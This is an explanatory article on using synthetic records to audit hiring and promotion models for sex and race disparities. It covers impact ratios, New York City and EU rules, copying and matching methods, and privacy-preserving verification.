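# Synthetic Data for Auditing Hiring Models for Sex and Race Effects

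## What a hiring audit measures and why auditors use synthetic data

A selection model scores, ranks or filters applicants or employees for hiring or promotion. It may narrow résumés to a shortlist, predict how well each candidate would do the job, or grade answers to a questionnaire. To find out whether such a model treats people differently by sex or race, an auditor runs records of people through it and compares the outputs. Auditors often cannot get records of real applicants, or get them without each person's race, so many use synthetic records instead, which are artificial records of people.

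The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, to check their data for bias. New York City and the EU each have a rule on when synthetic data is acceptable, and the two rules take opposite approaches.

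### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the model selects. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate among the groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the model selects 30 of the men and 20 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. Some models only score applicants, and a recruiter makes the choice. In that case, the city's rule replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group who score above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then calculates the impact ratio in the same way.

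The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978 to set out how they would handle pre-employment tests. The agencies wanted a practical way to identify serious discrepancies. They noted in the Guidelines that smaller gaps could matter and that larger ones might not when few people had applied. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, show why the number of applicants matters. They compare the firm above with a second one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, which also gives an impact ratio of 0.67. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have been 0.67 against men. A chi-squared test estimates how often chance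 alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The result is about 61% for the small firm and about 10% for the large one, so neither meets the 5% cutoff that courts often use.

Courts have never treated the four-fifths rule as the legal test for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face disproportionately excludes one group, whatever the employer intended. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Even when a plaintiff shows a disparity, the employer can defend the practice as job-related, and the plaintiff can respond by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

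In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department declared the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional, and the EEOC has since sent a plan to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend the Civil Rights Act and that private and state-law claims remain available.

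### Disparity and effect

An impact ratio measures a disparity, which is a difference in outcomes between groups as they are, whatever its cause. Many people who ask whether a model discriminates want to know about the effect of sex instead, such as whether a particular woman would have got the interview had she been a man. Answering that question requires a counterfactual, a statement of what would have been the case had some fact been different.

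Two hypothetical models show how much the answers can differ. Model A selects everyone with five years of unbroken employment and does not take sex as an input. Model B subtracts points from every record marked "female", but the women who apply to it have stronger records than the men.

| | Men selected, of 100 | Women selected, of 100 | Women selected if marked "male" | Disparity | Effect of the sex entry on women |
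|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 points | 0 |
| Model B | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 10 points |

Model A fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.67. Model B passes with a perfect 1.0 while costing ten women an interview.

Statisticians write the difference in terms of potential outcomes. Let *Y* be 1 if the model selects an applicant and 0 if it does not. *Y*(man) is the value *Y* would take if the applicant were a man, and *Y*(woman) the value if the applicant were a woman. The effect of sex on one applicant is *Y*(man) − *Y*(woman). Nobody observes both terms for the same person. Write *E*[… | women] for the average among women who applied, and likewise for men. The disparity is then

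*E*[*Y*(man) | men] − *E*[*Y*(woman) | women].

Adding and subtracting *E*[*Y*(man) | women], the rate at which the model would select the women if they were men, splits the disparity into two parts:

{*E*[*Y*(man) | women] − *E*[*Y*(woman) | women]} + {*E*[*Y*(man) | men] − *E*[*Y*(man) | women]}.

The left-hand bracket is the average effect of sex on the women in the pool. The right-hand bracket is the gap that would remain if the model treated every woman as a man, which reflects other differences between the two groups of applicants. If the effect of sex means the effect of changing the sex entry, Model A's ten-point gap is 0 + 10 and Model B's zero gap is 10 − 10. Auditors can calculate the sum from real selection records but not its two parts, because the middle term is counterfactual.

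The phrase "if she were a man" is also ambiguous. Let *f*(*s*, *x*) be the model's output for a record with sex entry *s* and other contents *x*. An auditor can change only the sex entry, which gives *f*(man, *x*). But a woman who had lived as a man might have a different work history and therefore different record contents, *x*(man), so her outcome would be *f*(man, *x*(man)). For Model A, suppose that ten of the 80 women it rejected had interrupted their careers to raise children and would not have done so as men. Changing only the sex entry still has no effect. Changing both the entry and the work history raises the number of women selected from 20 to 30, so the effect is the whole ten points. Which figure to call the "effect of sex" is partly a moral and legal question. Calculating the second figure also requires a causal model, a set of equations that specify which variables influence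 which, and by how much.

To measure a disparity, auditors need synthetic records that resemble the actual applicants in each group, in the right proportions. To measure an effect, they need records that represent the counterfactual accurately, and the mix of applicants matters less. New York's law requires only impact ratios, so an auditor can comply with it and find no fault in Model B.

### Why real records are hard to get

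Privacy law is one obstacle, especially to auditing for race effects. Van Bekkum (2025) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that deleting ethnicity from a model's inputs does not stop the model from sorting people by ethnicity, since a postcode or a combination of innocuous facts can stand in for it. To check for this, an auditor has to compare the inputs or outputs with people's actual ethnicity. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of such data in principle. It makes an exception for explicit consent, but in many situations an organisation cannot obtain valid consent. Auditors of a Dutch government system for detecting fraud in student grants had no ethnicity data and tested for bias against groups outside the law's protected categories instead.

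Even where the law allows collection, the data are incomplete. Auditors described their first round of audits in an account that the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published as New York's law came into force in 2023. The vendor often stores the model's outputs, while only the employer knows the applicants' race and sex. Applicants can choose whether to disclose these, and many do not. Employers also tend to have this information more often for applicants who were interviewed or hired than for those who were not.

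That last habit shrinks the sample and can also distort the impact ratio. Suppose a model selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 38 of 100 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.76. The employer has race on file for everyone selected but for only half of those rejected. The auditor therefore counts 50 selected out of 75 white applicants and 38 out of 69 Black applicants, rates of 67% and 55%, and reports a ratio of 0.83. The reported ratio is above the four-fifths threshold even though the true ratio is below it and both groups were equally willing to disclose their race.

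Small groups are hard to audit even when every record is complete. In the city rule's worked example of 2,571 applicants, the tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women. By race, the lowest impact ratio is 0.84, for Black applicants. The rule also requires the auditor to split the pool by sex and race together, and one of those ratios falls below 0.8. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.789 against white men. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Because the 17 women are under 2% of the pool, the auditor may omit their ratio, but must then justify the omission and publish their number and selection rate. Seventeen real records are too few to establish much about how the tool treats this group. An auditor can generate 17,000 synthetic ones, but these add no information about what such women's real records look like.

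A tool that no employer has used yet has no records of use. For other tools, records exist, but some owners withhold them because they see legal risk in sharing them. Local Law 144 imposes duties on employers and employment agencies but not on the vendors that sell the tools, and the auditors in the IAPP account found some vendors reluctant to share data, partly because they feared liability. Employers also have reason to be cautious, since they must publish the ratios, and a poor one invites scrutiny from regulators and others. Raghavan and Kim note that employers already had strong reasons to avoid attention under the 1978 Guidelines, because a finding of adverse impact obliged them to validate their tests, which was costly.

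American data on race and sex at work may soon become scarcer. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual EEO-1 report, which has required companies with at least 100 employees to count their workers by sex, race and job category since 1966 (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The report covers employees, not applicants, so ending it would not remove the records that audits use. But New York's law takes its categories from the report, and employers that no longer had to file it would have one less reason to ask about race and sex.

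### When the law lets synthetic data stand in

The final rule that New York City adopted in 2023 divides data into two classes. Historical data are data that an employer or agency collected while using the tool to assess people. Test data are any other data used in an audit, which includes synthetic records, although the rule doesn't mention them.

An audit must normally use historical data. An employer may use test data if too little historical data is available for what the rule calls a "statistically significant bias audit", but the published summary must then explain why and describe how the auditor generated or obtained the test data. In the rule's examples, an employer about to use a tool for the first time may use either test data or other employers' historical data. An employment agency with six months of records, too few on their own, has the same choice, but must contribute its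 own records if it uses other users' data. An employer whose three years of records are sufficient may not use test data.

"Statistically significant" is an awkward phrase here because significance is a property of results. An audit of a million records that found no disparity would not be significant in the ordinary sense. Presumably the city means enough data to detect a disparity if there is one. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, leaves the threshold to the auditor. It also sets no requirements for test data, to allow for "flexibility and development of best practices".

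The same document forbids auditors to infer or impute the race or sex of applicants who did not state it. An auditor therefore may not estimate a real applicant's race from a name and address. Oddly, when there is too little historical data, the same auditor may invent an applicant and assign that applicant a race, and need only disclose having done so.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, on using special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. These are the data that the GDPR protects most strictly. Providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market, may process such data "exceptionally" and only as far as strictly necessary. One condition is that the provider could not find and correct the bias effectively with "other data, including synthetic or anonymised data". The provider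 must also keep a written record of why other data would not have worked.

An auditor in New York can use artificial data only after showing that real data are inadequate. The EU requires companies to show that artificial data are inadequate before they use real data on race. Neither rule includes a method for deciding whether data are inadequate.

Article 4a replaces Article 10(5), which gave the permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The second paragraph of Article 4a extends it, under the same safeguards, to organisations that use high-risk systems (which would include an employer with a bought-in hiring tool) and to providers and users of other AI systems where bias could lead to unlawful discrimination. The regulation that made this change appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The duties for high-risk systems in fields such as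 recruitment do not apply until 2 December 2027. The European Union wanted the permission to apply earlier so that companies could lawfully test for bias while they prepare.

Another condition bars other parties from receiving or accessing the data. On a plain reading, this excludes independent auditors, though a company might argue that an auditor working on its instructions is not another party. If the plain reading holds, outside auditors in Europe have a further reason to use synthetic records when testing for racial bias.

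All of this concerns race much more than sex. EU directives prohibit discrimination on six grounds, and van Bekkum counts four of them as special categories under the GDPR: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. The other two are age and gender. A European employer can therefore compare a model's selection rates for men and women under the GDPR's ordinary rules, without first considering whether synthetic data would be enough. The employer must consider that first if the comparison also involves race, such as one between Black women and white men.

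### Kinds of synthetic records and the facts nobody observed

Auditors make three kinds of synthetic records. Copied records come from a statistical model fitted to real records. The model captures patterns such as the link between age and length of service, then produces new records with roughly the same patterns. Simulated records come from distributions and relationships that the auditor specifies, for instance that 40% of applicants are women and that experience averages six years with a given spread. Matched résumés are two or more résumés that are identical except for a signal of sex or race, such as a name.

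These methods need different amounts of real data. Matched résumés need little beyond a plausible template. Simulated records need none, although an auditor would be wise to base the distributions on some evidence. Copied records need a real dataset, which must include race if the copies are to include it. This matters for a European company because Article 4a requires it to rule out synthetic alternatives before using data on race, and those alternatives may be impossible to build without such data.

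Whichever method the auditor picks, the audit may depend on up to three things that no dataset of past applicants contains. One is the model's output for a changed record, *f*(man, *x*) for a woman whose record is *x*. This output is missing because nobody submitted that record, but an auditor who can run the model can compute it exactly by submitting the altered record. The only difficulty is getting access to the model, which can be a serious problem if the vendor is reluctant. An auditor who has only a file of past scores must estimate the output.

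Even with full access to the model, an auditor cannot observe the record a person would have had under another sex or race, *x*(man), because the person never lived that life. The auditor has to assume that record, either explicitly in the equations of a causal model or implicitly by leaving the rest of the record unchanged.

Employers also have no job performance ratings for applicants they did not hire. An auditor can compare selection rates without these ratings, but needs them to test whether the model rejected good workers more often in one group than in another, or whether its scores predict performance equally well for both groups. Much the same issue arises when an employer defends a practice as job-related. A synthetic dataset can include ratings for rejected applicants, but they depend on an assumption about how those applicants would have performed, and rerunning the model cannot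 check that assumption.

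## Synthetic records learned from real employee records

An employer that will not release its personnel file can instead give an auditor synthetic records modelled on it. In *Leveraging Synthetic Data to Advance Organizational Science*, Wang, Loignon and colleagues recommend such records to researchers who study workplaces. Organisations withhold real data to protect privacy and to keep an edge over competitors. Researchers often don't share their data either. Wang and colleagues cite a count in which only 150 of 394 requests to psychologists produced any data.

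Measuring a disparity on copied records requires no counterfactual about sex or race, but the copy must preserve the relation between a person's group and the features that the selection model uses. If the women in the real file have shorter service than the men, the women in the copy must too, by about the same amount and in the same kinds of job. If the real file lacks sex or race, someone has to add them from another source first. Even a perfect copy of a personnel file contains only people the employer hired.

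### How to make a copy

A file with 29 columns has far too many possible combinations of values for anyone to estimate how common each one is. A standard solution is to model one column at a time, because any joint distribution equals a chain of conditional ones:

*p*(*V*₁, …, *V*₂₉) = *p*(*V*₁) × *p*(*V*₂ | *V*₁) × … × *p*(*V*₂₉ | *V*₁, …, *V*₂₈).

The term *p*(*V*₂ | *V*₁) is the distribution of column 2 among people with a given value in column 1, and each later term conditions on all the columns before it.

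Barrientos, Bolton and colleagues (2018), in *Providing Access to Confidential Research Data Through Synthesis and Verification*, used this chain to create an artificial version of the US federal civil service. Their first column was a person's career, the sequence of agencies they worked for. Sex came next, then race, education, age and a few other personal facts, followed by job details such as occupation, grade and pay. To create an artificial employee, the computer draws a career, then a sex from the distribution among people with similar careers, then a race given the career and sex, and so on to the last column.

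For race and pay, among other columns, the team used classification trees. A tree splits the real employees into smaller and smaller groups using yes-or-no questions about earlier columns, and stops when another question would barely improve the prediction. Each artificial employee is sorted by the same questions and receives a value drawn at random from the real employees in the same group. A racial difference in pay can therefore enter the synthetic data only if some tree along the way uses a question about race or something correlated with it, because otherwise Black and white employees with the same answers draw their pay from the same group.

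Modellers also have to prevent impossible combinations. Some federal occupations require particular degrees, and for most jobs a published table sets basic pay from the pay plan, grade and step. Barrientos and colleagues therefore drew the plan, grade and step before the pay. In the real file, 2.7% of employees reported different races in different years, partly because the government had changed its categories. Redrawing race every year could easily have produced far more switching than that, so the team drew a single yes-or-no variable for whether an employee's reported race ever changed, and kept race constant for everyone with a "no".

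Wang and colleagues demonstrate a generative adversarial network, which does not use the chain but instead trains two neural networks against each other. The first turns random numbers into records, and the second learns to distinguish those records from real ones. Training continues until the second network can hardly distinguish them. The modeller then feeds new random numbers to the first network to produce as many records as the audit needs.

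Wang and colleagues contrast learned records with simulated ones, whose distributions the researcher has to specify. Because a network learns from the original data, they write, "there are no distributional assumptions". Barrientos and colleagues hold that a synthetic copy can reflect only the assumptions built into the model that produced it. Their view is safer for an auditor, because a tree that stops early and a network trained on too few records both simplify the data, whether or not anyone documented it. A modeller can at least read a tree to see whether it uses race.

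### The synthetic federal workforce

The synthetic civil service records are based on a real file of 3,511,824 employees from 1988 to 2011, with 29 variables, 607 agencies and about 800 occupations. The file leaves out the Defense Department, the Postal Service and classified or sensitive posts. Barrientos and colleagues made one synthetic version and ran the same pay regressions on both files. The regressions compare the basic pay of each racial group with that of white employees of the same sex, holding constant age, education, occupation, bureau and year. The results below are approximate percentages.

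| Pay gap with comparable white employees | Men, synthetic | Men, real | Women, synthetic | Women, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian and Alaska Native | −0.6% | −1.9% | −0.9% | −2.7% |
| Asian | −2.8% | −4.0% | −1.1% | −1.0% |
| Black | −2.1% | −3.6% | 0.0% | −0.3% |
| Hispanic | −1.4% | −2.9% | −1.3% | −2.1% |

Someone with only the synthetic file would have reached mostly correct conclusions. Men in all four minority groups earn less than comparable white men, and women in three of the four earn less than comparable white women, while Black women earn about the same as white women. Barrientos and colleagues describe the synthetic and real estimates as fairly similar, and for Asian women they are almost identical.

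But in the other seven comparisons the synthetic gap is too small. It is a little over half the real gap for Black men and a third of it for American Indian and Alaska Native women. The copying seems to have weakened relations with pay in general, not just those involving race. For men, a year of education after high school goes with 1.3% more pay in the synthetic file and 2.1% more in the real one. This weakening does the most damage in an audit, where people tend to read a small gap as good news.

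The largest error is in how Black women's pay changed over time relative to white women's. In the real file, Black women earned 0.3% more than comparable white women in 1988 and about 1.4% less by 2011. The synthetic file shows a change only from 0.1% more to 0.2% less, and it wrongly shows Black women catching up after 2000. The widening gap was one of the study's two main findings about federal pay, and someone with only the synthetic file would have missed it. The synthetic file also shows Hispanic men earning more than comparable white men in the last few years, though they never do in the real file.

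The study tests pay gaps among employees, and nobody ran a selection model on either file. Its regressions also hold occupation and bureau constant, whereas an impact ratio holds nothing constant, so a synthetic file might reproduce the relation behind an impact ratio better or worse than it reproduced these pay gaps. The study does show that a careful copy of a very large file can get the direction of most group differences right but understate their size.

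### Checking a copy against the real file

Barrientos and colleagues paired the synthetic file with a verification server, a system that holds the real data and lets analysts check whether a particular synthetic finding holds up there without seeing the data.

Suppose an analyst wants to check whether Black men really earn at least 1% less than comparable white men. The server randomly divides the real employees into 50 groups and runs the regression in each. It counts the groups in which the gap is at least 1%, adds a little random noise to the count, and uses the noisy count to estimate the share of such groups. For Black men the estimated share was 0.99, so the analyst could rely on the finding. For American Indian and Alaska Native women it was 0.97, although their gap in the synthetic data was only 0.9%, so the synthetic data probably understated the gap. For Black women it was 0.003,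 which rules out an average gap as large as 1%.

The server can check trends in the same way, by calculating the share of groups in which the gap moves in the direction the synthetic file indicates. For Black women after 2000, that share was 0.14, so an analyst who saw it would know not to report that they had caught up.

What the analyst learns depends heavily on the question. For Black women over the whole period, the server returned 0.99 because their position worsened in both files, but the real decline was 1.7 percentage points and the synthetic one 0.3. The 0.99 for Black men likewise confirms a gap of at least 1%, but not that 2.1% is the right figure. Barrientos and colleagues describe a stricter question, which is whether the real estimate lies within 50% of the synthetic one. For a synthetic gap of 2.1%, that means a real gap between 1.0% and 3.1%. The real gap for Black men was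 3.6%, so most of the 50 groups would presumably have fallen outside the range. An auditor checking an impact ratio should therefore ask whether the real ratio is below 0.8, or within a few hundredths of the synthetic one, because asking only whether the groups differ would reveal much less.

The noise is there because exact answers leak information about individuals. Its size comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect what a system releases. Let *D* and *D*′ be two versions of a file that differ in one person's record, and let *A* be the procedure that produces the answer. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every possible answer *o*,

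Pr(*A*(*D*) = *o*) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(*A*(*D*′) = *o*).

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, the value in this study, changing one person's record can make any answer at most 2.7 times as likely. Each employee belongs to only one of the 50 groups and can change the count by at most one, so noise with a typical size of one is enough, and it hardly affects a count out of 50. But every further question adds its own ε to the total, so a custodian who strictly limits the total must eventually stop answering.

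The synthetic file itself came with no such guarantee. The team tested it by simulating an intruder who combines it with public data on federal employees. The intruder could correctly guess the race of fewer than 15% of the employees, and could have learned the race of more than half of those from tables the government already publishes.

Verification also needs a lot of data. If a file has 500 employees, each of the 50 groups would contain only ten, too few for a regression with many variables. Barrientos and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not always effective on small samples. Many employers' files are that small, and so are many of the sets of employees an auditor wants to compare.

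### Why small groups suffer most

Take a real file in which a selection model selects 50% of the larger group and 38% of the smaller one, an impact ratio of 0.76. Now suppose that the copying process has too few examples of the smaller group to learn what sets it apart, and gives a fifth of that group's synthetic records the features of the larger group. The model selects those records at 50% and the rest at 38%, so the smaller group's selection rate is

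0.8 × 38% + 0.2 × 50% = 40.4%.

The ratio becomes 0.81 and the model passes. In general, if the real ratio is *r* and a share *m* of the smaller group's records resemble the larger group, the copy gives a ratio of *r* + *m*(1 − *r*). In this example, one such record in six would have been enough to reach 0.8.

Copying can also create a disparity. Suppose the real selection rates are 50% for the larger group and 45% for the smaller, a ratio of 0.90, and a fifth of the smaller group's synthetic records are so incoherent that the model rejects them all. The smaller group's rate falls to 36% and the ratio to 0.72. An auditor who sees only the synthetic records cannot tell whether either error has occurred.

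*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) investigates why synthetic data represents some groups less accurately than others. A small group supplies fewer examples, so chance affects its estimates more. A group may also have relations among its variables that are too complicated for the generator to represent. Noise added for privacy also distorts a small count more than a large one.

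They separated these causes using artificial data with six yes-or-no variables and 40,000 records. When they cut one group from half of the records to a tenth, every generator they compared without strong privacy noise copied that group less accurately than the other. When they kept the groups the same size but gave one an extra dependency among its variables, the simpler generators copied that group less accurately. The two effects added up. A generator that looks for the best structure for the whole file tends to choose one that suits the 90% but is too simple for the remaining 10%.

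The same thing happened with real people's records. Andrey and colleagues generated synthetic versions of US census records for nearly 490,000 people from five states, with about ten times as many white people as Black people. For each pair of variables, they tabulated a group's real and synthetic records, calculated what percentage of the synthetic records would have to move to another cell for the two tables to match, and averaged over all pairs. The results below are for AIM, a generator that reproduces selected tables of counts and was among the most accurate in the study.

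| Error in copying, % | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone, no privacy noise | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| One model for everyone, ε = 10 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| One model for everyone, ε = 1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Separate model for each group, no privacy noise | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Separate model for each group, ε = 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
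| Separate model for each group, ε = 1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 8.5 |

With one model for everyone, the error for Black people is roughly three to four times the error for white people, even without privacy noise. The data include about 45,000 Black people, more than most employers have on their entire payroll, so a shortage of examples can hardly be the main reason for the gap. Fitting a separate model to each group cuts the error for Black men from 12% to 3% without noise, which suggests that the shared model was the larger problem. At ε = 1, separate models barely help because each one learns from fewer records with the same amount of noise.

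The copies did better as training data. Andrey and colleagues trained models to predict income and scored how well they ranked people, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Models trained on the AIM copy at ε = 10 scored 0.8 points lower for white men and 1.4 points lower for Black men than models trained on real records. A copy can evidently be good enough to train a model and still misrepresent a minority by more than an auditor could accept.

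A private copy needs much more noise than a single answer from a verification server, because every table that the generator uses must be protected. If a custodian divides ε = 1 evenly over 20 tables of counts, each count gets noise with a typical size of 20. That is a 2% error for a cell of 1,000 white men, but it is larger than the group of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women in New York City's worked example.

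### Private copies made for fairness audits

Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, tested private copies as a tool for auditors. The auditor receives the real data, immediately makes a private copy, and deletes the original so that there are no real records left to steal. All later audits use the copy. Yuan and Wang ran prediction models on the real and the copied records and compared the share of women and of men who received a positive prediction. None of their data concern hiring, but a hiring audit uses the same calculation.

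One dataset comes from the 1994 US census, and the models predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. On the real records, one model's rates for men and women differed by 19.3 percentage points. The average difference across 100 synthetic copies was 1.1 points. With another type of model, the difference fell from 17.2 points to 0.5. The copies preserved more of the difference in records from COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending, where it fell from 13.1 points to 8.1.

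The way the generator chooses what to preserve probably explains part of the loss. It measures the table of counts for each variable and for selected pairs of variables. It picks the most strongly associated pairs that can form a tree, a network of links with no loops. Any two variables without a direct link are related only through the variables between them. Suppose sex and part-time work have a correlation of 0.4, as do part-time work and getting an interview. If the tree contains only those two links, the correlation between sex and interviews in the copy is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, whatever it was in the real data.

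Yuan and Wang are more positive about their results, concluding that synthetic data approximate the fairness of real data well. They calculated six fairness measures for each of five combinations of data and model, and the average difference between the real and synthetic values was always below 0.1. That threshold is too easy to meet, because a copy with no sex differences at all would have met it in four of the five combinations. All six measures would be zero in such a copy, so its average error would equal the average of the real values. For the census model with the 19.3-point gap, that error would be 0.092, only slightly worse than the actual copies' 0.078.

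Their more useful result is that the copies became more accurate when the auditor set the generator to preserve the link between sex and the real outcome. An auditor who knows which group differences matter can protect them this way, though the copies lose some accuracy elsewhere. For a hiring audit, that would mean preserving the tables that link sex and race to the features the selection model uses, if the vendor is willing to name those features.

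### Artificial CVs from donated ones

Most of this work concerns tables of numbers and categories, but many hiring tools process CVs. *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo, 2025) presents 1,730 artificial CVs for testing such tools. Between June 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected 1,211 real CVs from volunteers in Europe, who also stated their age, gender, religion and other personal characteristics. Removing duplicates and unusable files left 948 to work from.

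Their generator starts with a job sector, a length of experience and a personal characteristic, such as being a woman. It finds the donated CVs that match and calculates how many entries such a CV typically has in each section. It then assembles a new CV from pieces of the matching ones, swapping in universities and employers from similar people's CVs. To protect the donors, it proceeds only if at least 20 real CVs match. Because a woman's artificial CV is made from real women's CVs, differences between women's and men's careers can carry over directly, much as they do with separate models for each group.

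Saldivar and colleagues recruited 300 people online to judge whether CVs were real or artificial. The participants were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The artificial CVs closely match the donated ones in their balance of men and women and share of people from ethnic minorities.

Saldivar and colleagues report that the threshold of 20 matching CVs left large gaps in the dataset. No artificial CV has more than one personal characteristic, because too few donors shared any combination of two, so none belongs to a woman from an ethnic minority, for example. The dataset therefore cannot supply the impact ratios for sex and race together that New York's rule requires. Christianity is the only religion given in the dataset, and no CV belongs to a disabled person. The CVs cover six job sectors, and 87% of them show either at most four years of experience or at least fifteen.

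Assembling CVs from pieces also produced careers that made little sense. A research assistant graded the initial 2,218 generated CVs for coherence, and the team discarded 488 of them (22%). Some were plainly wrong, such as one for a salesperson with a high-school diploma and expertise in schizophrenia therapy. The team also excluded unusual careers that it accepted were possible, such as a master's degree in microprocessors followed by a doctorate in law. Real applicants sometimes have such careers. If migrants, or people returning to work after raising children, have them more often than others, a coherence check removes some of the records on which a selection model might treat these groups differently.

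Saldivar and colleagues compared the artificial and donated CVs one characteristic at a time. This shows whether the dataset has the right share of women, but not whether women's CVs differ from men's as they do in reality, and that difference determines an impact ratio. The judges' verdicts on individual CVs can't show it either. Under the project's ethics protocol, the team must destroy the donated CVs after publication. In Yuan and Wang's scheme, the auditor deletes the real data as soon as the copy exists. Deletion protects the people in the data, but afterwards nobody can check the copy against the original.

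### Choosing the question before making the copy

Wang and colleagues hope that a good synthetic copy will give very similar results to the original in any analysis. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, argue that no copy can guarantee this and still protect privacy. They rely on a 2003 result showing that anyone who gets accurate enough answers to enough simple questions about a dataset can work out the private facts of nearly everyone in it. This applies whether the answers come from a live system or a synthetic file.

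An attacker does not need many questions to recover private facts from averages. *AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) answered a simulated attacker's questions with precise averages over a set of people who each had one hidden yes-or-no fact. Once the number of questions reached 60% of the number of people, or 240 questions for 400 people, the attacker recovered every fact in every trial.

A custodian must therefore choose which analyses will be accurate on the copy. Kulynych and colleagues give the 2020 US census as a good example. The Census Bureau decided in advance which statistics mattered, such as the population counts used to draw electoral districts, and designed the noise it added to the data to keep them accurate. Critics have objected to the results, partly because of unequal effects on different groups, but users at least know which figures they can rely on. For unplanned analyses,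 Kulynych and colleagues consider synthetic data suitable for exploration, where a mistaken finding is only a hypothesis to be tested on real data.

If the auditor and the employer both know that a hiring audit needs only one particular tool's impact ratio, the employer can run the tool on the real records and report the ratio, so the auditor does not need a synthetic copy. A copy is more useful when the auditor wants to compare several tools or does not yet know where a disparity might be, but no one can guarantee its accuracy for such open-ended uses.

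Opoku and Banahene propose a stricter form of verification. Before anyone opens a reserved sample of real records, the custodian writes down which copies to test, which analyses to run and how much error to accept. As controls, the test must reject a scrambled file, which keeps each column's distribution but destroys the relations between columns, and accept a fresh sample of real records treated as if it were synthetic. If either control gives the wrong result, the test is uninformative.

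They applied the procedure to public data, comparing the prediction errors of models trained on synthetic copies and on real records. They did not measure selection rates. In the main round of tests, on census data from two states and a set of telescope measurements, a Gaussian copula, a simple statistical method, passed all three times. Neural-network generators passed once in 18 attempts. In the next round, on two more states and with a tighter tolerance, the copula again passed every time, and none of the 12 neural-network copies passed.

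The copula passed only narrowly. Opoku and Banahene set the tolerance by calculating how close a sample of real records would usually come and rounding that figure up. Without the rounding, no copy would have passed in the second round. The networks had only 4,000 records to learn from and used default settings. In a separate trial with 16,000 records they passed, but on data that the researchers had already examined. An employer with a few thousand records might therefore do better with the simpler copula.

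The scrambled file is the easiest part of this procedure for a hiring auditor to adopt. It passed in two of Opoku and Banahene's earlier datasets, and they excluded those cases because the test clearly could not detect a bad copy. For an impact ratio, an auditor would shuffle the copy's race column, which removes any link between race and selection, and then run the shuffled copy through the same accuracy check as the unshuffled copy. If the shuffled copy passes, the check is too lenient to detect the loss of group differences. Yuan and Wang's threshold of 0.1 would have failed this test in four of their five comparisons.

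## Adding sex or race to records that lack it

If an employer never recorded race, the auditor has to get it from another source. Suppose the employer's file lists each applicant's occupation and employment gaps, and a census lists residents' occupation and race. Neither source shows how race relates to employment gaps. Because both include occupation, the auditor can match on it to create synthetic records that contain occupation, employment gaps and race. Statisticians call this statistical matching or data fusion, and it works the same way for sex. Stern and Brown of the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, describe a case in which researchers added race to 2013 credit bureau records by matching them with a large US government survey on zip code and age.

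### Joining two files through what they share

To make one joined record, the auditor draws an occupation, copies the employment gaps of a randomly chosen applicant in that occupation, and then draws a race from the census figures for the occupation. If 30% of warehouse workers in the census are Black, every synthetic warehouse worker has a 30% chance of being Black, whatever that person's employment history. Write *o* for the shared variables, *x* for those found only in the employer's file and *r* for race. The joined file then has the distribution

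*p*(*x*, *o*, *r*) = *p*(*o*) × *p*(*x* | *o*) × *p*(*r* | *o*).

The formula assumes conditional independence, meaning that among people with the same values of the shared variables, race is unrelated to anything found only in the employer's file. *Statistical Matching using Fractional Imputation* (2015) describes this assumption as heavily used in practice. An auditor who instead gives each applicant the race of the most similar person in the census can easily make the same assumption without noticing. Most such methods make it implicitly, according to *Data Fusion for Joining Income and Consumption Information* (2020), which credits the point to a 1972 comment by Sims.

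Koo, Lim and Sohn (2026) note in *Statistical Matching via Schrödinger Bridge beyond Conditional Independence* that the conditional independence assumption implies the imported variable has no predictive power once the shared ones are known. The method therefore sets the racial gap within each occupation to zero, so a joined file can show a disparity only if it arises because Black and white people work in different occupations.

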